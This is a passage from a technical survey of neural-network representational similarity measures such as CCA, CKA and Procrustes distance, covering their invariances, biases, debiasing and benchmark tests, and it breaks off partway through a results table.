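Weighting distinguishes losing the strong signal from losing the weak one, but it makes the score depend on the scale of the neurons. The rescaled copy has weights of 6 and 18, so its score with the changed layer is 0.25, compared with 0.75 for A. The score is also asymmetric. Taking the weights from the changed layer instead of the rescaled copy raises their score from 0.25 to 0.75.

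Rotations can also change the score, because each weight is a sum of absolute dot products. If one canonical direction has dot products of (1, 0) with two neurons and another has (1, 1), their weights are 1 and 2. After a 45-degree rotation of the neurons, both weights are 1.41. Isotropic scaling and constant offsets do not change the score. Permuting the neurons does not change it either, because each weight is a sum over all neurons, although Klabunde and colleagues list the measure as sensitive to permutations.

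The survey also describes a compromise between CCA and Procrustes, a metric by Williams and colleagues in which a number α from 0 to 1 controls how far the directions are equalised. The metric is invariant to all invertible linear transformations at α = 0, but only to rotations and isotropic scaling at α = 1. For A and the changed layer, the best cosine similarity is 0.5 at α = 0, 0.84 at α = 0.5 and 0.9 at α = 1. The user has to choose α, and at intermediate values the result also depends on the overall size of the activations.

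### Early claims about training and width

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to argue that networks need far fewer directions than they have neurons. In a CIFAR-10 network, they restricted a fully connected layer of 512 neurons to the 25 directions that matched best between two training runs, and accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. They needed many more dimensions to reach the same accuracy when they chose neurons at random or by activation strength.

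They also compared each layer during training with its own final state. Layers nearer the input settled earlier, with an exception at the very top, so they proposed *freeze training*, which stops updating the lower layers one after another as training proceeds. In their experiments, this saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. Morcos and colleagues later found the same bottom-up order in recurrent language models. As one would expect when comparing two stages of the same training run, Euclidean and cosine distances also showed this order, though less clearly.

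The SVCCA paper also suggested that the middle layers of independently trained networks have little in common. Kornblith and colleagues found clear correspondences with CKA, but not with SVCCA at any cut-off they tried, so the measure probably caused much of the apparent dissimilarity.

Morcos and colleagues used projection-weighted CCA to compare groups of five networks trained on either correct or random CIFAR-10 labels. The random labels were the same for every network in the group. Early layers were equally similar in both groups, but later layers were much more similar among networks trained on correct labels than among those trained on random ones. Networks that had memorised random labels resembled each other no more than they resembled a network trained on correct labels. Euclidean and cosine distances did not distinguish the two groups, as expected for networks initialised independently.

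The same study compared networks from a quarter to seven times the standard width and reported that wider networks learn more similar representations. To keep comparisons fair, the researchers used 128 randomly chosen filters from each final layer, which is every filter in the narrowest networks but only 128 of 3,584 in the widest. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that sampling few neurons makes both CCA and CKA underestimate similarity. The bias would therefore weaken the reported effect of width, as Morcos and colleagues expected.

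Kornblith and colleagues later used CKA to reproduce the finding that wider networks learn more similar representations. They also found that similarity levels off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. Nielsen and colleagues observed the same effect of width on synthetic data. In Brown and colleagues' ResNet20s, however, matched neurons agreed hardly any better at greater widths, so wider networks may converge on the same subspaces but not the same neurons.

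Morcos and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and CCA distance across these networks, and suggested that similarity between training runs might predict accuracy without a validation set. But wider networks were both more accurate and more similar across runs, so width could explain most of that correlation. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that similarity would predict which of several equally wide networks performs best.

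## Centred kernel alignment

CCA gives weak signals as much influence as strong ones, whereas centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes signal strength into account. CKA compares pairs of inputs within each layer, so it doesn't need to match neurons between layers. Kornblith and colleagues drew on neuroscience, where researchers already compared brain areas, people and species in this way. Statisticians have known the simplest version of CKA since 1976 as the RV coefficient.

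### From activations to similarities between inputs

For two activation matrices A and B, recorded on the same N inputs, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute each layer's Gram matrix, K = AAᵀ and L = BBᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activation vectors for inputs i and j. Both tables are N × N, however many neurons the layers have.
2. Centre both tables. With H = I − 11ᵀ/N, where 1 is a column of ones, the centred tables are K_c = HKH and L_c = HLH. Their rows and columns all sum to zero.
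3. Multiply matching entries and add up the products to get ⟨K_c, L_c⟩. Dividing by (N − 1)² gives the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent.
4. Divide by the Frobenius norms of the two tables, so that overall scale cancels:

CKA = ⟨K_c, L_c⟩ / (‖K_c‖‖L_c‖).

The result lies between 0 and 1. In the worked example, A responds to the animal (3h1) and the light (h2), while the changed layer has h3 in place of h2. Their Gram matrices contain these dot products:

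| Pair of photographs | Layer A | Changed layer |
|---|---|---|
| Any photograph with itself | 10 | 10 |
| Same animal, different light | 8 | 8 |
| Different animal, same light | −8 | −10 |
| Different animal, different light | −10 | −8 |

The sum of products is 1,296, and each table's squared norm is 1,312. CKA is therefore 1296/1312, or 0.988.

Centring the activations before step 1 has the same effect as step 2. Without centring, constant offsets can make unrelated layers look alike. For example, if one layer has the single neuron h1 + 10 and another has the single neuron h2 + 10, their uncentred Gram matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their CKA is 0.

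### The same score from pairs of neurons

If A and B are already centred, then

⟨K, L⟩ = trace(AAᵀBBᵀ) = ‖AᵀB‖²,

and so

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖‖BᵀB‖).

AᵀB holds the dot product of every neuron in A with every neuron in B, so linear HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between neurons of the two layers. This form also takes less computation and memory when there are more inputs than neurons. For 50,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons, a Gram matrix has 2.5 billion entries, while AᵀB has about 17 million.

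It is easy to see why rotations drop out. For an orthogonal matrix Q, the Gram matrix of AQ is AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ, which is unchanged. Neuron order drops out too, since permutations are orthogonal. Doubling every activation multiplies the Gram matrix by four, and the normalisation removes that factor. Linear CKA equals 1 only when the centred Gram matrices are proportional, which means that the layers differ by at most a rotation or reflection, an overall scale and constant offsets. (A narrower layer may first need extra columns of zeros.)

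### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

The dot product is only one choice of *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two activation vectors are. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs in each layer, which keeps CKA invariant to isotropic scaling.

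CKA with an RBF kernel can detect nonlinear relationships. The changed layer contains the light signal h2 only as the product of h1 and h3, so linear CKA gives 0 when comparing it with a layer whose only neuron is h2. RBF CKA between the same two layers is 0.03 when σ equals the median distance and 0.17 when σ is 0.4 times the median.

Even so, RBF CKA does not detect what the changed layer has lost. The changed layer's score with A is 0.993 when the bandwidth is the median distance and above 0.999 when it is 0.4 times the median, because every photograph still has the same nearest neighbour. A very small bandwidth makes the comparison meaningless, because each input then resembles only itself, both Gram matrices approach the identity, and CKA approaches 1 for any two layers.

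In most of Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, the linear and RBF kernels gave similar results, and most later studies use the linear one. Narrow RBF kernels also need more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models using 1 to 40 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Most versions of CKA became stable at 10 images per class, but the RBF version with a bandwidth setting of 0.2 needed 30.

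### An L2 distance between Gram matrices

CKA is the cosine similarity of two centred Gram matrices. Scaling both to norm 1 therefore gives the identity from the section on Lp distances:

‖K_c/‖K_c‖ − L_c/‖L_c‖‖² = 2 − 2·CKA.

CKA is also an L2 comparison, but it compares tables of similarities between inputs instead of tables of activations. It requires both models to be given the same inputs in the same order but, unlike a plain L2 distance, doesn't require neuron 5 in one model to correspond to neuron 5 in the other.

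The identity also makes scores near 1 easier to interpret. A CKA of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.2, and a CKA of 0.995 to a distance of 0.1. The changed layer's CKA of 0.988 corresponds to a distance of 0.16. For clustering or mapping several networks, the distance √(2 − 2·CKA) is better than 1 − CKA, which can violate the triangle inequality.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study the same comparison without scaling the tables to norm 1. They divide each Gram matrix by its layer's number of neurons and take the root-mean-square difference over all pairs of inputs:

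CKD² = ‖K_c/D_A − L_c/D_B‖² / N².

Earlier work had shown that this distance equals the average distance between the signals that linear readouts would decode from the two layers over random tasks. Unlike CKA, it depends on overall scale, which the researchers acknowledge may be undesirable. They chose it because its statistical errors are easier to analyse, and do not claim that it is a better measure of similarity.

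### Directions weighted by their variance

A centred Gram matrix is a sum of patterns over the inputs, each with its own strength:

K_c = Σ λ_i u_i u_iᵀ.

The patterns u_i are the layer's principal components, scaled to length 1, and λ_i is proportional to the variance along the i-th component. For A, they are h1/2 with λ = 36 and h2/2 with λ = 4. Writing μ_j and v_j for the same quantities in B,

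CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / (√Σλ_i² √Σμ_j²),

where the sum in the numerator runs over all pairs of components. Replacing every λ and μ with 1 gives the mean squared canonical correlation, if the layers are equally wide. CCA and linear CKA thus measure the same overlaps between components but weight them differently.

Because the weights are products of two variances, CKA favours strong components more than their share of the variance suggests. If B copies A but replaces one component k with an unrelated pattern of equal variance, then

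CKA = 1 − λ_k² / Σλ_i².

The light signal makes up 10% of A's variance, but replacing it lowers the score by only 16/1312, or 1.2%. In a layer with 100 equally strong components, replacing ten would lower the score by 10%.

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandaita and Gerken (2026) propose a multi-scale version of CKA. They rescale the centred Gram matrix and add a constant to every entry, which turns it into a table of probabilities for a random walk between inputs. They then raise the table to the power t, which gives the probabilities after t steps, and apply CKA. Centring removes the constant part, so the result is the formula above with every λ and μ raised to the power t. Larger values of t therefore favour strong components even more. With t = 2, the changed layer's score rises from 0.988 to 0.9998. The measure may still be useful for other purposes, and they report leading results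 in several parts of the *ReSi* benchmark. A second version multiplies the tables from several layers together, so one score can compare whole networks.

### Errors in both directions

The table compares the example's layers with A. The last row is the layer that keeps A's weak neuron and replaces the strong one.

| Layer | CKA | L2 between scaled Gram matrices | Centred Kernel Distance | Mean squared CCA |
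|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubled copy | 1 | 0 | 13.6 | 1 |
| Rescaled copy (3h1, 9h2) | 0.22 | 1.25 | 40 | 1 |
| Changed layer (3h1, h3) | 0.988 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Strong neuron replaced (3h3, h2) | 0.01 | 1.41 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

CKA handles the first three copies as intended and, unlike CCA, distinguishes losing the strong signal from losing the weak one. But it ranks the rescaled copy and the changed layer in the wrong order if the goal is to measure what a later layer could read.

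The accuracy of a linear classifier that relied on information about the light would fall to chance on the changed layer, yet most researchers would take a CKA score of 0.988 to mean that the two layers are nearly identical.

The rescaled copy scores only 0.22, even though a ReLU network can compute the same function with either the copy or A. Standardising the neurons first would fix this case but would also discard their relative strengths.

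### Too few inputs for the width

Unlike CCA, CKA remains usable when a layer has more neurons than inputs, but unrelated layers can then have high scores. This happens because the diagonal entries of each Gram matrix compare an input with itself, so they are large in both layers. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons with independent random activations of variance 1. Each diagonal entry is then about 4,096, while a typical off-diagonal entry has a magnitude of about 64. With 1,000 inputs, the diagonal makes up about 80% of the squared norm, so the Gram matrices of two such layers are similar even if the layers are unrelated.

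Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite a formula for the chance level. For random layers of equal width D, it reduces to

CKA ≈ D / (D + N + 1).

For 4,096 neurons, the chance level is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Real layers usually have lower chance levels because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The chance level depends on the effective number of directions, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², known as the participation ratio. This ratio equals D when all directions are equally strong and is 1.2 for layer A.

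Murphy and colleagues tested this by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns. The formula gives about 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000. A debiased version stayed near zero throughout.

They then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain scans of people who viewed the same pictures. For fMRI, with 720 images, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the scans were matched to the correct images than when they were shuffled. For MEG, a faster method with coarser spatial detail, shuffling made no difference. Debiased CKA was near zero for shuffled data and small but positive for correctly matched fMRI. Only the debiased version reproduced a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble the networks' early layers and later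 areas resemble later layers.

**Debiasing** removes the comparisons of inputs with themselves. Let K₀ and L₀ be the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. An unbiased estimate of HSIC by Song and colleagues is

[trace(K₀L₀) + (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀL₀1)/((N−1)(N−2)) − 2(1ᵀK₀L₀1)/(N−2)] / (N(N−3)).

The last two terms replace ordinary centring, which would make the diagonal entries nonzero again. Using this estimate for all three HSIC values in CKA gives debiased CKA, which can be negative.

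With only four inputs, the worked example shows how large the correction can be. One can list all 24 ways of reordering the inputs of one layer while keeping those of the other fixed. For the changed layer, the average CKA with A over these orderings is 0.41, and one ordering in six gives a perfect 1. The average for the rescaled copy is the same. For both layers, the debiased score works out as

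(CKA − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41).

Debiasing lowers the changed layer's score only slightly, from 0.988 to 0.979. The rescaled copy's score falls from 0.22 to −0.32, because 0.22 is less than the average for a random ordering. Debiasing corrects for the small number of inputs but not for the extra weight CKA gives to strong signals.

The unbiased estimate of HSIC also allows CKA to be computed in small batches. The ordinary estimate would be badly biased in batches of 256, where the chance level for 4,096 random neurons is 0.94. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) averages the unbiased HSIC over batches before taking the ratio. This converges to the same value for any batch size, so there is no need to store a Gram matrix for the whole dataset.

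### Calibration against shuffled inputs

Shuffling can also set a threshold for any similarity measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, usually 200 times, and record the score each time. They take roughly the 95th percentile as a threshold τ and report

calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score. If s is 0.85 and τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25. A perfect match still scores 1. With four inputs, no score would pass, because even a perfect match turns up in one shuffle out of six.

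Gröger and colleagues' method also corrects for searching through layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. More layers give more chances of a high score, so deep networks look more similar than shallow ones. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the highest CKA was larger for networks of 128 layers than for networks of two. Calibrating each pair of layers separately did not solve this. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of one network, record the highest score, and repeat. They then set the threshold from these highest scores.

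They used this method to re-examine the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the proposal that models represent the world more similarly as they get larger, even if some learn from images and others from text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Layer widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs, so chance levels varied widely. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation remained about 0.85 for a measure of whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both models.

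Gröger and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent convergence in CKA came from width and depth, but that models increasingly place the same inputs near each other. The second finding is well supported. The first needs qualifying, since a correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86 but not zero. Calibration also tests only against the possibility that two layers are completely unrelated, which is easy to rule out for two networks that process the same photographs.

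The shuffles must keep any groups in the data intact. Tokens from one text resemble each other, as do neighbouring positions in one image, so shuffling them individually would set the threshold too low. Shuffling whole texts or images avoids this.

### What remains biased, and the case for an unnormalised distance

Debiased CKA still has some bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. One does exist for the squared Centred Kernel Distance, which only adds and subtracts HSIC values.

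Their estimator corrects a second source of bias, which arises when the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population. HSIC(K, K), which compares a layer with itself, includes comparisons of each neuron with itself, and these inflate the value. The estimator leaves them out. Because the inflated values are in CKA's denominator, CKA tends to be too low when researchers sample only a few neurons, as Kang and colleagues found.

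With ε = 1/N + 1/D_A + 1/D_B, for N sampled inputs and D_A and D_B sampled neurons, the variance of the estimator is below

C(CKD²·ε + ε²),

where C is a constant that depends on how extreme the activations are. For clearly different layers, the typical error in the squared distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as √ε. For nearly identical layers, it shrinks as fast as ε. The complexity of the inputs does not appear in the rate, so photographs need not require more samples than simple stimuli. Xiong and colleagues found the predicted pattern in random networks, in image networks trained on ImageNet and in recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys.

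The bound is a reason to sample about as many inputs as neurons. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons from each network, ε is 0.003. Increasing the inputs to 100,000 reduces it only to 0.002, because the limited number of neurons is then the main source of error. This advice matters most in neuroscience, where electrodes reach only a fraction of the neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron in a layer. If they want to compare only the two layers they recorded, sampling neurons adds no error, and more inputs keep reducing the error that remains.

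Estimates of a squared distance can be negative when two layers are very similar. When comparing several networks, Xiong and colleagues correct this by replacing the whole table of HSIC values with the nearest one that points in space could produce. This reintroduces a little bias but never increases the table's total error.

### A few dominant inputs

More inputs do not help if a few of them determine the score. Nguyen and colleagues found a case of this in image networks that were very deep or wide for the amount of training data. When they plotted the CKA between every pair of layers within one network, many consecutive layers formed a large square of scores near 1, which they call the *block structure*. It looked different in each training run, and the blocks of two runs had low CKA with each other.

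*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) showed that the layers in a block share one dominant principal component. When the first component explains nearly all the variance in both layers, the weighted formula reduces to (u₁ · v₁)², the squared cosine of the angle between those components. The layers' other components then hardly affect the score, whether or not they agree.

The 2022 study traced the first component to particular images. In a 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most test images had small values along this component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These few images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. Filling the whole image with the same shade of blue produced even larger activations in the network from the first run, but filling it with plain white did not.

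Nguyen and colleagues then left the dominant images out of the comparison. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three training runs they examined, and removing the top 1% was enough in one of them. RBF and cosine kernels gave weaker blocks than the linear kernel, but all the kernels they tested were sensitive to the dominant images. Penalising any first component that explained more than 20% of a layer's variance during training also eliminated the block, without reducing accuracy.

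The high scores partly reflected a real similarity, since the layers passed on the same strong signal. In the 2020 study, removing some layers within a block caused little loss of performance. But a reader who sees a CKA near 1 will probably assume that the layers treat most images alike, when the score may only describe how they separate blue backgrounds from everything else.

A single extreme input can bring the CKA of two unrelated layers close to 1. Suppose the layers respond to 1,000 inputs, with activations spread evenly over 100 directions. Their CKA is about 0.09 by chance, but it rises above 0.99 if one input has activations 100 times as large as the others in both layers. Something similar should happen when two language models both have massive activations at the first token and the rows of the activation matrices are tokens. The score will then mostly reflect the difference between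 the first token and the rest in both models.

### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

If only one of the two layers has the extreme input, the score falls instead. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derive how far. They take a centred layer and make a copy in which a fraction ρ of the inputs keep their activations, while the activations of all other inputs move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

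(ρ/(1−ρ)) · (‖m‖²/s) · √R.

Here m is the average activation vector of the unshifted inputs, s is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and R is the participation ratio. The direction of the shift does not matter.

Suppose the two night photographs in layer A move along the second neuron, away from the day photographs. Half the inputs stay fixed, so the first factor is 1. The day photographs average (0, 1), s is 10 and R is 1.22, which gives a limit of 0.11. A shift of 10 already reduces CKA to 0.35, even though cats and dogs are as easy to separate as before and day and night are easier to separate. If the two dogs move instead, the limit is 0.99, because that shift strengthens the signal that was already dominant.

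The theorem also covers a single outlier, since moving one input has the same effect after centring as moving all the others the opposite way. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical length, CKA tends to about 0.001 as the outlier moves further away, even though the other 9,999 inputs have identical activations in both layers. Moving the outlier only 32 times the typical length, in a direction the layer did not previously use, lowers CKA to about 0.7.

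Such a shift has no effect on anything the network computes afterwards if the weights of the next layer are orthogonal to the shift's direction. Davari and colleagues also proved that moving one class of inputs away from another can lower CKA even when the same linear classifier still separates them with the same margin. In further experiments, they optimised networks directly to raise or lower their CKA scores, and changed the scores greatly without substantially changing the networks' behaviour.

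Arguably, ordinary training does not move half the inputs far away along a useless direction, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages it. A low score after such a shift also correctly reflects a change in the distances between inputs. Single outliers are a more realistic concern, because dominant images and massive activations arise without anyone trying to manipulate CKA. In either case, neither a low nor a high CKA is good evidence of whether two networks behave alike. Recomputing the score without the few inputs that have the largest activations takes little effort and shows how much the score depends on them.

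## Tests of which measures track real differences between networks

Because nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, researchers test a measure by checking whether its scores agree with something else they know about the networks. In *ReSi*, Klabunde and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. *Grounding by design* means creating groups of networks, such as some trained on correct labels and some on random ones, and checking whether similarity scores are higher within groups than between them. This assumes that the difference in training changed the layer being compared. *Grounding by prediction* means checking whether networks that behave more differently also have activations that the measure scores as less similar. This assumes that the difference in behaviour arises in that layer, and that networks that behave alike are also similar internally.

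Which measure performs best can depend on the test. In the worked example, CCA rates the rescaled copy as more similar to A than the changed layer is, and CKA ranks them the other way round. A test based on what a linear classifier can read from a layer would therefore favour CCA, while a test based on which photographs lie close together would favour CKA.

### Finding the same layer in another network

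Kornblith and colleagues proposed a deliberately simple test. If two networks have the same architecture but started from different random weights, the layer in the second network most similar to a given layer in the first should be the one at the same depth. They trained ten small convolutional networks of ten layers each on CIFAR-10 and tried this for every layer except the output layer, in every pair of networks.

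| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 times the median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
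| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Guessing among nine layers would be right 11% of the time. The CCA family therefore did little better than chance, and the plain mean correlation did much worse than chance, which suggests that it consistently gave certain wrong layers the highest scores. Width is a likely cause, because CCA scores between unrelated layers rise with width, and the first layers have 16,384 columns when flattened, for 50,000 training images.

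Linear HSIC is CKA without the normalisation, so dividing by the two layers' norms accounts for the whole improvement from 22.2% to 99.3%. Without this step, a layer with large activations can get a high similarity score with almost any other layer.

The gap between CKA and CCA largely disappeared in transformers. Kornblith and colleagues ran the same test on the 12 encoder sublayers of their ten translation models, using 75,804 tokens. They recorded activations at four points in each sublayer:

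| Measure | After normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |

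Every measure did far better than chance, which is 8.3% for 12 sublayers. On the residual stream, CCA found the right sublayer much more often than linear CKA. The layers here all have the same width, and there are far more tokens than neurons, so CCA's problems with wide convolutional layers don't arise.

Balogh and Jelasity, in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the test with ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. Linear CKA found the right block 96.1% of the time in the ResNets, but only 34.8% of the time in the transformers. Projection-weighted CCA scored 12.5% in the ResNets and 8.3% in the transformers, which are the chance levels for 8 and 12 blocks. A measure that always chose the same block would get the same scores.

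The Procrustes distance also did badly, at 19.2% and 18.3%. Differences in scale may be the reason, because the paper's formula centres the activations but doesn't divide them by their norms. A layer with small activations can then be the closest match for many different layers.

The test assumes that layers at the same depth do the same work. This is plausible for a network whose layers change the activations a lot. But in a vision transformer, each block adds to a shared residual stream, so neighbouring blocks may hold nearly the same activations. The test counts a match with the next block as a failure, the same as a match with a block at the other end of the network.

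Kornblith and colleagues also compared CKA with the accuracy of classifiers trained on individual layers. They made a convolutional network much deeper by repeating its layers eight times, which lowered its accuracy from 93.9% to 91.3%. According to CKA, more than half the layers of the deep network were very similar to the last one. This was consistent with the classifiers' accuracy, which stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

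### Sensitivity and specificity

A measure can pass the layer test and still miss changes that affect what a network can do. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* therefore tests whether measures respond to such changes (*sensitivity*) and don't respond to changes without such an effect (*specificity*). It mainly compares linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA. All activations were first centred and divided by their Frobenius norm.

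To test specificity, the researchers took five pairs of BERT models with different pretraining seeds and compared every layer with every other, within and between models. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so changing the seed affected the distance more than even a large change in depth. CKA distinguished layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance was in between, and distinguished layers once they were four or five apart.

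To examine sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a BERT layer and compared the result with the original:

1. Delete the components with the least variance first.
2. Train a linear classifier, or *probe*, on what remains, to tell whether a film review is positive or negative.
3. Measure the distance between the reduced layer and the original.
4. Count the deletion as detected once this distance exceeds the average distance between models with different seeds.

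BERT's last layer has 768 components, and the probe was 80% accurate before any deletion. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Deleted before detection | Components left | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the change, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This follows from the weight that CKA gives to strong components. If λ_i is proportional to the variance along component i, then the CKA between the original layer and the reduced one is

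√(Σ_kept λ_i² / Σ λ_i²),

whereas the best cosine similarity after rotation, on which the Procrustes distance depends, is

√(Σ_kept λ_i / Σ λ_i).

Deleting the day-or-night signal from layer A, for example, leaves a CKA of 0.994 but a cosine similarity of 0.949.

The threshold in step 4 makes this test stricter than it looks, because a measure must score a harmful deletion as a bigger change than a new seed. This assumes that seeds make little difference, which is true of probe accuracy in these models but not of everything a model does.

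### Rank correlation with accuracy

The same study replaced these intuitive tests with a more general procedure. It starts with a set of layers or models and a task, and takes the most accurate one as the reference. For each of the others, it records the difference in accuracy from the reference and the distance between its activations and the reference's. It then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if both put the layers or models in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

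The table gives Spearman rank correlations. For the rows marked "average", the researchers ran the test separately on each layer.

| What varies | Measure of accuracy | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT seed and layer | Probe, question answering (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT seed and layer | Probe, film reviews (SST-2) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
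| BERT seed and deleted components (average) | Probe, film reviews (SST-2) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT fine-tuning seed (average) | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (average) | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (average) | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-14 seed and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
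| ResNet-14 seed and layer | Probe, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet-14 seed (average) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

The researchers could not compute projection-weighted CCA for the ResNets because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs. The last row uses values from the study's appendix because two columns in the summary table appear to be swapped.

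CKA did best when depth varied, and projection-weighted CCA did best for deleted components and fine-tuning seeds. Procrustes distance never came first in the first four rows, but it was always within 0.02 of the best measure. This makes it the safest choice of the three when one doesn't know what kind of difference to expect.

A simplified case suggests why the measures perform differently. Suppose two layers have the same principal components but different strengths, s_i in one and t_i in the other. The squared Procrustes distance is Σ(s_i − t_i)², so every difference in strength adds to it. CCA is unaffected by these differences, and CKA is mostly sensitive to those in the strongest components.

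HANS is a set of sentence pairs on which a model fails if it relies on overlapping words to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The 100 BERT models in this test were fine-tuned from one pretrained model with different seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the chosen part of HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Although the activations came only from ordinary sentences, models whose activations were further from the best model's tended to differ more from it in accuracy on HANS. Some variation between seeds that looks like noise therefore reflects real differences in behaviour, and a measure that ignored all variation between seeds would miss them.

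How well CKA tracked HANS accuracy depended heavily on the layer, which its average doesn't show. In the middle layers 6 and 7, its correlations with accuracy were 0.64 and 0.66, slightly higher than those of the other two measures. In the last layer, its correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA.

None of the measures worked well when the networks started from different initial weights and were tested on inputs unlike their training data. This was true for the 100 smaller BERT models that varied in both pretraining and fine-tuning seed, and for 100 ResNet-14s that differed only in training seed. The ResNets were tested on 19 kinds of image corruption, such as noise and blur. For altered contrast, the Procrustes correlation was −0.225, so networks further from the best one by this measure tended slightly to be closer to it in accuracy.

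The researchers suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these sets, or that differences in pretraining and fine-tuning are harder to account for together. Any measure would also be limited here because two models can have equal accuracy but fail on entirely different inputs.

### Six tests and 24 measures

*ReSi* includes many more measures and kinds of network. Klabunde and colleagues applied 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). They ran six tests:

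- **Accuracy difference:** do models with more dissimilar activations differ more in accuracy?
- **Output difference:** do they differ more in their individual predictions?
- **Label randomisation:** can the measure separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or fully random ones?
- **Shortcuts:** can it separate models by how reliably an artificial clue in the training data gave away the answer?
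- **Augmentation:** can it separate models by how much their training inputs were altered?
- **Layer order:** within one model, do layers become less similar as the distance between them grows?

Every test except the last uses the final hidden layer. The table shows results for BERT on film reviews, followed by ResNet18 on 100 classes of ImageNet. Jaccard similarity measures how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both layers.

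| Test (BERT / ResNet18) | Linear CKA | Procrustes | One-to-one matching | Projection-weighted CCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.09 / 0.07 | −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
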